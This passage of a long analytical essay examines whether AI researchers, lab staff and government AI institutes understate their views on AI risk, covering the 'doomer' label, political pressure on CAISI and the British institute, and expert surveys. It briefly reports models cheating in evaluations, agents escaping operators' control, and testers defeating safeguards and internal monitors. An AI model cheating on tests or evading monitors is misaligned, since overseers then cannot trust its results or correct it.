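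Staying at a lab would be evidence that a researcher is not worried only if most worried researchers left, and they have several reasons to stay. Hubinger has said he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. Stanciuc reads Hubinger and Coxon as accepting the same facts, including that a company which stops will lose the lead to its least worried competitor, but disagreeing about whether that justifies continuing to work there. An alignment researcher may also reasonably think that their work lowers the risk and that a replacement would do it less well. As Tech Brew noted, The New Yorker quoted a researcher, still employed at Anthropic, who often wondered whether "maybe we should just stop." Lambert believes that a substantial group of frontier lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, hold views like Coxon's.

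These reasons are also convenient for people with unvested shares. An employee who would lose millions by leaving has a motive to find the argument about less careful competitors convincing, and may come to believe it entirely. Listeners can't tell from an employee's decision to stay whether careful thought or financial interest led them to accept the argument.

Hubinger did not make as visible a sacrifice as Coxon. He kept his job, and his chief executive broadly agreed with him within days. He did risk annoying his employer shortly before its share offering, and his own shares would have lost value if the warning had scared off investors. But people who consider such warnings marketing would say he stood to gain. His record since 2022 is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he risked in September, because he was saying the same thing when there was no share offering to promote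 or endanger.

Although one resignation reveals little about the people who stay, many resignations can change the makeup of a company's staff. If the rates in the example held for five years and the lab hired nobody, the worried share of the staff would fall from 50 to 38 percent. The workforce would then appear calmer in a survey than it had at the start, even though nobody had changed their mind or hidden anything.

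## The doomer label in academic machine learning

A professor who warns about AI has no unvested shares to lose, and one with tenure is hard to fire. The more likely penalty is that colleagues stop taking the professor seriously. "Doomer", a word from outside the field, has become a convenient way to express that judgement, which academics were making before the word came into use.

### Where the word came from

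In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil (the point at which oil production starts to decline for good) used "doomer" for anyone who expected society to collapse as a result. Some applied it to themselves, including Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who advised readers of his website to adapt their homes for the apocalypse and to consider not having children. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a young man who had stopped trying. Journalists soon began writing about "climate doomers", who thought it was too late to prevent a breakdown of civilisation.

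Many of these doomers had given up hope of preventing the disaster. Applied to AI, the word suggests a fatalism that most of its targets don't share. *What is an "AI doomer"?* points out that even people who think extinction highly probable, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, generally believe it is worth trying to avoid.

Critics of AI warnings used many insults before "doomer". Yampolskiy's 2021 list of disparaging terms for the worry and the people who held it has more than thirty entries, including "AI weenies", "neo-fear" and "nerd Apocalypse", but not "doomer".

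Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, helped spread the word "doomer" in AI. Guillaume Verdon, an engineer writing under a pseudonym, began outlining its ideas in the summer of 2022. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, many of the movement's supporters blamed doomers. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* reports that one entrepreneur called the dismissal "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen also saw the crisis as a conflict between accelerationists and doomers. But a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part, and that the directors mainly feared they could no longer supervise Altman.

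Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, had called himself a doomer in a post that August. In the post, which Dazed (2023) reproduced, he also said he sided with e/acc on nearly everything except building human-level AI.

By 2025 the word had reached the White House, where David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He argued that five American companies were competing closely, so it looked unlikely that one model would dominate the others, though he added that this could change. Three months later he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025). He was now using the word to explain why people were worried, which requires no view on whether they are right.

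After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Trump called fears about AI a hoax and grouped them with climate change and the Russia investigation. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him repeating this by speakerphone to thousands of technology executives and investors at a conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang of Nvidia had taken his call on stage. Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 percent and suggested that the AI leaders giving warnings had ulterior motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Days later he called doomsday predictions "hurtful" and said there had been enough of them (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

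### Who counts as one

People disagree about how worried someone has to be to count as a doomer. Some draw the line at a p(doom) of 10 percent, while others reserve the word for people above 80 percent. More than half of the 1,580 researchers in the survey that Scott Alexander cited would meet the first definition or come very close. Evan Hubinger might not meet the second, since he said only that his estimate was above 10 percent.

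This vagueness makes the label more of a deterrent. A researcher who thinks extinction is only plausible enough to justify some precautions can end up having to defend the view that it is nearly certain.

Some sceptics distinguish between doom and other concerns about AI. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) separates AI safety from AI doom, and *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) also covers the risks that Kaplan, a computer scientist, considers real. A worried academic can therefore easily avoid the label by studying the reliability of AI systems and never mentioning extinction. The research may be just as good, but readers could not tell from the paper that its author was worried about anything worse than a faulty product.

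### How small reactions add up

A worried academic's career can suffer even if nobody sets out to punish them. A reviewer may find a paragraph about extinction unscientific and mark the paper down a little. A co-author may ask to cut the paragraph. Members of a hiring committee may prefer a candidate they won't have to defend to the rest of the department, and good students may apply to another group.

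Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior researcher must get past five people or committees to get a permanent job, and that the "doomer" label lowers the chance of success with each by 5 percent. The overall chance then falls by about 23 percent (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77), even though each of the five could sincerely say they had treated the researcher fairly.

A junior researcher who foresees this will leave the paragraph out from the start. In the threshold formula, with F at 4, M at 1 and no reward, a tenured professor who expects a sanction of 0.1 will warn of a danger if they put its probability above 0.82, while a student who expects a sanction of 0.8 will warn only if they put it above 0.96. The professor may then hear no worries from students and assume they have none.

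The label can also become more accurate over time. If moderately worried people keep quiet, those still speaking will mostly be the most alarmed, which gives other moderate researchers another reason not to speak. Glenn Loury made a similar argument about shunned views.

### What researchers have said about the pressure

The oldest worry in this testimony is that the whole field could lose its funding. AI has been through "winters", periods in which funders lost interest and research budgets collapsed. Yampolskiy's list of arguments against concern includes "Keep it Quiet", the argument that public talk of danger could bring on another winter or government regulation. He had encountered this worry himself as a co-author of the 2016 paper on malevolent AI, which worried senior researchers, though he doesn't say that they threatened anyone. Earlier winters followed broken promises rather than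 warnings of danger, and investment has grown enormously since 2016, so the fear looks misplaced in hindsight, although a doctoral student at the time could not have known that.

A second, more personal argument in the survey is "I don't want to make important AI researchers angry at me". Yampolskiy lists it among objections for future analysis and names nobody who holds it, so it is evidence that the fear existed but doesn't show how many people felt it.

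In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scientific society for AI, considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Its members were sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", and suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. They may well have been giving their honest opinion, but a young researcher reading their report would have learned that the profession associated worry about losing control of AI with science fiction.

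Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that when someone first raises AI risk with a technical audience, one can see thought bubbles that begin "But, but, but". In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, some listeners deny the risks, and others accept them but argue against working on them, sometimes "because it's best not to mention them at all". Russell also saw "a kind of denialism" emerging among AI researchers, some of whom had begun to deny that their field could achieve its long-term goals. Russell is an eminent professor describing other people's reactions, and he doesn't mention any harm to himself.

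Yoshua Bengio wrote in 2023 that AI researchers find it psychologically hard to face the possibility that their own work could contribute to a catastrophe. This pressure would exist even without hostility from colleagues. A researcher who avoids the thought for this reason is not concealing a private opinion.

People who want to warn others about AI have also advised each other to tone it down. Yampolskiy repeats advice from research on teaching the public about AI risk: mention credible figures such as Russell and Bill Gates, avoid science fiction, and "do not present overly vivid or grave disaster scenarios". This may well work, but a researcher who expects a grave disaster and follows the advice will say less than they believe.

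All these witnesses are themselves worried about AI, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would benefit if safety research flourished. His survey records fears and insults but doesn't count rejected papers or failed job applications. Measuring a penalty would require something like sending reviewers the same paper with and without a paragraph on extinction, or sending hiring committees the same CV with "alignment" in one version and "reliability" in the other.

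Such experiments would have to be large. If the paragraph cut a paper's chance of acceptance from 50 to 47.5 percent, the 5 percent effect in the example above, researchers would need about 6,300 papers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. A study of a few hundred papers could therefore miss a penalty big enough to change careers.

### Academics who are simply unconvinced

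Many academics may say nothing about extinction because they don't expect it. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that people want power because evolution gave them that drive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Others reply that an AI might seek power anyway, because power helps with almost any goal. LeCun answers that a robot would destroy everything in its path while fetching coffee only if designers brilliant enough to build it were also foolish enough to leave out obvious safeguards.

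The science writer Michael Shermer objects that every doomsday scenario depends on a long chain of events and fails if any one of them doesn't happen. This objection is sound against a single scenario but weaker against the general worry, because there may be many routes to disaster.

Academics who stay silent because they find the arguments for AI risk unconvincing are not being reticent. Some sceptics are also familiar with the subject. Oren Etzioni, who wrote in 2016 that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity, had co-written an early call for work on AI safety in 1994.

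Other critics think the warnings do harm. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. It treats the story of an AI apocalypse as the industry's own narrative. The philosopher Émile Torres told Dodds that the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists was "a family dispute" that left out discrimination and environmental damage. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made it harder to deal with the harm AI already does.

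Someone who accepts this case could think there is a small chance of extinction and still decline to discuss it, because attention is limited and other problems are certain. To an observer, that silence looks the same as silence from fear of being called a doomer. Andrew Critch and Dan Hendrycks, who both run AI safety organisations, dispute the trade-off. They told Dodds that finding fair solutions to present problems is a crucial step towards dealing with catastrophic ones.

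A critic can give any of these reasons for disagreeing with a warning without calling anyone a doomer. Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, but he objected to attacks on Coxon's character and valued his account for showing what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking.

### The opposite pressure among safety researchers

In communities that expect a catastrophe, giving a low p(doom) can be embarrassing. Some people defend asking for the number as a quick way to find out whether someone takes the danger seriously. A newcomer who says "1 percent" may then seem not to have understood the problem, and if the people asking also make grants or offer jobs, saying "10 percent" is tempting.

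Yampolskiy documents the insults aimed at worried researchers, but his writing also shows how their side can discourage dissent. He writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to read the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. He sorts sceptics into types that include people with no training in AI safety, people who haven't read the literature, people who have misunderstood it and people with a conflict of interest. Someone who had read it carefully, understood it and disagreed would be hard to fit into any of these types. He also says that healthy scepticism keeps scientists honest and that sceptics are smart and ethical people. But he wants safety researchers to be "non-compromising", and one of the remedies he relays for misinformation about superintelligence is to "create reputation costs" for those who spread it.

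He began calling some opponents "AI risk deniers" in 2015, and *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) used the phrase in The Nation. "Denier" has much the same defect as "doomer", since it implies that the other person refuses to face facts.

Prominent sceptics also face attacks on their honour. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called the psychologist's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. Pinker had apologised for any offence his posts gave, but denied making personal attacks. He is famous and works in another field, so the quarrel is unlikely to hurt his career. A young alignment researcher who had come to agree with him might keep quiet after reading the letter.

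Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that he saw e/acc partly as a response to the "moral judgemental-ness" of effective altruists. The remark carries some weight because he is on the worried side himself, but it is about how effective altruists treat people who build AI. There is less direct evidence that safety researchers punish their own members for optimism. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate happens, sometimes praise long critiques that they mostly disagree with, but people who no longer expected such a reception may already have left.

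### Refusing to give a number

Some people who think hard about AI risk won't state a p(doom). Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people trying to reduce the risk should abandon the term because it is ambiguous. It can cover different periods, and it can mean either the overall chance that AI kills everyone or the chance that it does so if somebody builds superintelligence. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20 percent chance that it kills everyone if they do, could honestly answer 10 percent or 20 percent.

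Others refuse to give a probability of AI catastrophe because of what listeners infer from it. If people treat any figure above 10 percent as a commitment to drastic policies, a researcher who gives one will have to defend policies they may not support. A person could put the chance at 20 percent and still oppose a ban on advanced AI, perhaps because they expect a ban to fail or create new dangers.

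Refusing to give a probability of AI catastrophe is reticence only if it leads listeners to underestimate how worried the speaker is. A researcher who refuses but describes in detail which outcomes they fear, and how likely each seems, gives the public more information than a bare percentage would. Listeners learn almost nothing from a flat refusal, because a researcher whose estimate is 1 percent may refuse for fear of safety researchers' judgement, and one whose estimate is 50 percent may refuse for fear of their department's.

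### Whether the stigma has weakened

Worry about extinction is more respectable than it was in 2009. In May 2023 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AAAI, whose panel had wanted to reassure the public, gave alignment a special track at its 2025 conference. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

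Eminent signatories had the least to lose, so their willingness to sign is little guide to what a student risks by speaking. But their signatures do make it easier for a student to speak, because the student can now cite two Turing Award winners instead of a science-fiction writer. A conference track helps by supplying reviewers who already think the subject is worth studying. It helps less if someone wants to write about extinction itself, since a paper on alignment doesn't have to mention extinction.

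The change is probably uneven. In September 2026, Bender and colleagues still described a subculture that believes it is building "a machine god", and they put the word "whistleblower" in quotation marks. A student whose supervisor shared that view would have as much reason for caution as before. For American academics, the label may also have become less damaging among colleagues just as it became more damaging in Washington, where the president was calling the same worry a hoax.

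## Political pressure on government AI safety institutes

The president's opinion of AI warnings matters most to researchers who work for the government. A government AI safety institute tests the most capable models, often before release, for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It also develops better tests and advises other parts of the government, but it usually can't force companies to do anything.

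Staff at government AI safety institutes rely on politicians for their budget and mandate, and on companies for voluntary access to models. An alarming finding might therefore upset a minister who wants AI investment, a company that could refuse access next time, or both.

### The American institute

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST announced early agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI and suggest safety improvements.

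The institute's position weakened soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Its first director left in February 2025, and Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. These are mostly recent hires, and the institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old. The institute survived, but its staff had learned how easily they could lose their jobs.

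In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's outside research partners. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, and it asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The instructions changed what partners should work on but did not include any request to alter results.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". Much of the testing continued, however, and according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group that tests AI for national security risks kept expanding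 under the new name.

The centre had three leaders in 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and nobody had given a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

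### What it may publish

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave some of the most sensitive work to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking abilities. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and companies submit these models voluntarily. The NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

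About a week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears are reasonable grounds for secrecy, since a detailed report on what a model can break into might help a criminal choose which model to use.

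On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish research again. In the letter, which his office reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the centre for exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The centre did resume some publishing. NIST (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and a joint British and American report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed six days later. News stories in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" were too sweeping. But every model assessment on NIST's list of the centre's publications since the 2025 renaming, both before and after the June order, is of a Chinese model. The last item about testing a model before its release dates from the Biden years, so the June order may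 have reinforced an existing pattern.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does contain alarming information about American models. It describes a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In another test, the leading American models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards. The report uses these numbers to show how far behind the Chinese model is, though a reader could also take them as a warning about American AI.

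The centre's silence about American models is not evidence that they are safe, and neither is the silence of a lab employee who would lose their job for speaking.

### A hoax, then a task force

Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September 2026, then asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November he had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

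"Super intelligence" is also the government's new name for AI. On 29 September Trump signed an order directing agencies to use it in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He has called anyone who doesn't use the term "the enemy". NIST updated its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Other agencies were slower, and some still wrote "AI" in December.

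This is the clearest example of politicians controlling the institute's language, and the new words are more dramatic than the old ones. "Superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect far beyond any human's, so an official who wants to warn about that possibility now has to distinguish it from a chatbot with the same name.

The effect on the centre's work is less obvious. NIST's official description of the centre's mandate, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, but the description does not mention extinction or loss of control. A researcher there who worried mainly about those two risks would struggle to show that they were part of the job.

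But despite what the president said in September, the centre could still write about some of the dangers that worry safety researchers. In October it published guidance with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency on AI agents that escape their operators' control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Under the guidance, companies should report such incidents to the government and share information publicly, though all ten practices are voluntary. In November NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

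Little is known about how the changes have affected its staff. Nobody has published a survey of them, or an account by a staff member of being afraid to write a report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to avoid repercussions for people still working there. Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House could mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

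### The British institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Three days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

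Researchers who studied discrimination by AI systems had good reason to see this change as a loss. The change restricted work on catastrophic risks much less, and the institute later funded alignment research through the Alignment Project.

UK AISI has also published findings that are unwelcome to AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, says that the institute's researchers found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested. In July 2026 it published a post about models cheating in its evaluations, and another about its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for several 2026 models list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from the American centre.

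Companies may accept findings of flaws in their models because they can fix the flaws before release and take credit for inviting the testers. A finding that a model should not be released at all would put more strain on a company's relationship with an institute. The public also can't see how much an institute leaves out to keep its access.

The British institute has more money than the American centre and closer ties to its government. ABC News puts the American centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer also counts a loan, which brings the American figure to about $15 million this year and makes the British budget almost six times as large. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. She can deliver bad news in person, but an adviser who sees the prime minister regularly also knows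 which news would be welcome.

### Has anyone softened a finding?

The evidence of political pressure is strong on scope and wording, fairly strong on jobs and budgets, and missing on the results themselves.

| Evidence | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Orders about scope or wording | New instructions to partners, two changes of name, the reported halt to model reviews, and the order to write "Super Intelligence" | The change from "Safety" to "Security", and less attention to bias |
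| Pressure through jobs and budgets | Threatened dismissals in 2025, the removal of Burns, and a small budget | Ministers control the budget, but no comparable dismissals are known |
| A risk finding softened for political reasons | No documented case | No documented case |

Proof of the third kind would resemble the climate reports that the New York Times described in 2005. Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil industry lobbyist, had edited drafts by hand so that the science sounded less certain. Readers could compare the scientists' words with his. No one has produced a similar draft from either AI institute, or a statement by an evaluator that a superior changed their conclusion.

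The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't compare a draft with the final version unless both become public. The government can also withhold an entire report instead of altering it, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check. The public is then less informed even if every evaluator tells their superiors exactly what they think.

Officials may also have had little need to pressure the American centre, because they could ignore it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government restricted their export in 2026. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If Congress gave the centre's findings legal force, people with money at stake would have a much stronger motive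 to interfere with them.

### The reward for a bigger threat

An institute that studies a danger can also gain by making it sound worse. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to enlarge their agencies' budgets because a larger agency brings them higher pay, more power and a better reputation. In threshold terms, the prospect of a larger budget adds to *a*, the immediate reward for warning.

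Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, but that if "some scary thing happens" there could suddenly be a lot of interest in strengthening the American centre. Its staff can see this too, which gives them a reason to exaggerate risks. The rivalry with China gives them another, since the centre's mandate includes looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models.

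The Kimi K3 report is some evidence against this suspicion. Its main finding was that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, was significantly worse at hacking than the best American models. It also reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, but added that the simulated network had no active defenders and that real networks would be harder to attack. An agency trying to frighten Congress would probably have put the successful attempt first and left out the caveat. However, an American administration would also welcome a finding that American models are ahead of China's.

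### What federal scientists have reported

Surveys of other government scientists give some idea of how often political pressure affects scientific findings. In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in science, sent questionnaires to nearly 5,500 scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency and received 1,586 replies (about 29 percent). Sixty percent of the respondents said they had personally experienced some political interference in the previous five years, and 224 people, or 17 percent, said they had been told to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information in an agency document.

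People who have suffered interference have more reason to answer such a questionnaire, so 17 percent is probably too high for the agency as a whole. Even if none of the scientists who didn't respond had ever received such an instruction, the 224 who reported one would be about 4 percent of everyone contacted. The true figure could also be higher than 17 percent if some scientists were too afraid to respond.

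In 2018 the same group contacted more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies and heard from 4,211, or about 7 percent. Roughly a fifth of the respondents said they had avoided working on climate change or using the phrase "climate change," although no one had ordered them to. With so few replies, the percentage is weak evidence about federal scientists in general, but the survey does show that hundreds of them censored themselves without any written orders for an investigator to find.

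AI evaluators may face less political pressure than environmental scientists, whose findings can lead directly to expensive regulations. But they may face more, because there are so few of them that a minister could easily guess who wrote an unwelcome paragraph. Their small number would also make it hard to keep a survey of one institute anonymous.

### Protecting the findings

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the American centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A second proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department.

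A law would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but would not make it independent. The commerce secretary could still choose a compliant director or bury a report. Congress could give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct, but American courts might not uphold these protections. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of supposedly independent boards while they were still challenging their dismissals.

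Scientific-integrity rules, which forbid officials to suppress or alter research for political reasons, protect the findings more directly. A case involving these rules arose in the Commerce Department in September 2019, after Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama and the local weather office told the public that it did not. The department's weather and oceans agency then issued an unsigned statement disowning the forecasters. In this case the political pressure favoured alarm. An outside panel found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken its integrity policy. He kept his position, and in 2025 Trump appointed him to lead the agency again.

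An executive order in May 2025 weakened the rules. It required agencies to undo the Biden administration's changes to their integrity policies and put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations, so a scientist with a complaint about one political appointee now has to take it to another.

A right to publish would help most with the problem that the June 2026 order created. Anthropic has agreed that it cannot veto METR's reports, and a government could make a similar promise to its own evaluators, with exceptions for dangerous details. For each model tested, the institute could publish the date, the subjects covered, and the name of any official who decided to withhold the results. Congress would then know which reports to request, without criminals learning anything useful.

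Two governments testing the same models also check each other. The British and American institutes published their Kimi K3 assessment on the same day, and neither could have changed the conclusion without the other noticing. They could also publish their assessment of the next American model on the same day.

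## What surveys show about private and public views of risk

Nobody has published a survey of staff at government AI institutes, but thousands of AI researchers have answered confidential questionnaires about risk, which are fairly close to a secret ballot. But to show that researchers say something different in public, someone would have to ask the same people the same question twice, once in confidence and once for publication under their names. If a group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent in confidence and 5 percent in public, incentives would be the most likely explanation, because the people, wording and date would be the same.

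No published survey of AI researchers seems to compare what the same people say in confidence and in public. Most surveys collect only confidential answers, while petitions and open letters collect only public statements, so anyone comparing the two has to use different people, different questions and often different years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the LEAP forecasting panel tracks its panellists' views every month, so it can show when opinion shifts. But it doesn't compare their confidential forecasts with what they say in public.

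Even a confidential survey answer can differ from what a researcher privately believes. A researcher who knows that newspapers will report the results might put the risk at 30 percent to raise alarm or at 0 percent to calm it, and will never have to defend either figure.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023, about 15 percent of those invited. Respondents imagined a time when machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and gave a probability to each of five long-run effects on humanity. The table combines the 2023 figures from 2,704 respondents, reported in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with the 2016 medians in *When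 Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The mean probability given for an extremely bad outcome is almost twice the median because a minority gave much higher figures. If nine researchers in ten said 5 percent and the tenth said 45 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 9 percent.

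*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) also reported a median probability of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome, among 738 researchers. So between 2016 and 2023, the typical researcher became less hopeful of an extremely good outcome but no more afraid of an extremely bad one. Some of the change may have come from a different mix of people, since AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2016 and six in 2023.

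AI Impacts also asked more directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Each respondent was randomly given one of three versions of the question. For the version about future AI advances in general, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent. For the version limited to the next 100 years, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent. For the version limited to catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 19 percent.

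These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But random groups of several hundred people should hold much the same views, so the extra five points in the median probably came from the wording. Mentioning loss of control may have brought a particular disaster to mind and made it seem more likely. A comparison between a confidential survey and public statements would need identical wording, because an effect of this size could be mistaken for reticence or exaggeration.

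The respondents' forecasts of AI progress were even more sensitive to wording. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. A reader quoted in the discussion of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought the contrast made no sense. Another suggested that respondents had taken "task" to mean something small and self-contained, which would leave out much of what a job involves. That might explain part of the 69-year gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

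In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who saw a substantial risk of disaster. Such a researcher could sincerely tell a reporter that AI will probably turn out well. If the reporter didn't ask about the worst case, readers would be reassured without learning that the researcher also saw this risk. Whether this counts as reticence depends on why the researcher left it out.

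AI Impacts released its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, in September 2026. As Scott Alexander noted, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, so the median was at least 10 percent. The increase since the 2023 survey may be very small, because between 38 and 51 percent of respondents had already given at least 10 percent then, depending on the question. The researchers answered the newer survey in 2024, so their views had two years to change before anyone could compare them with what researchers were saying in public in September 2026.

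### How 3 percent and 5 percent can both be true

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, reports a much lower figure. Researchers answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3.4 percent of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

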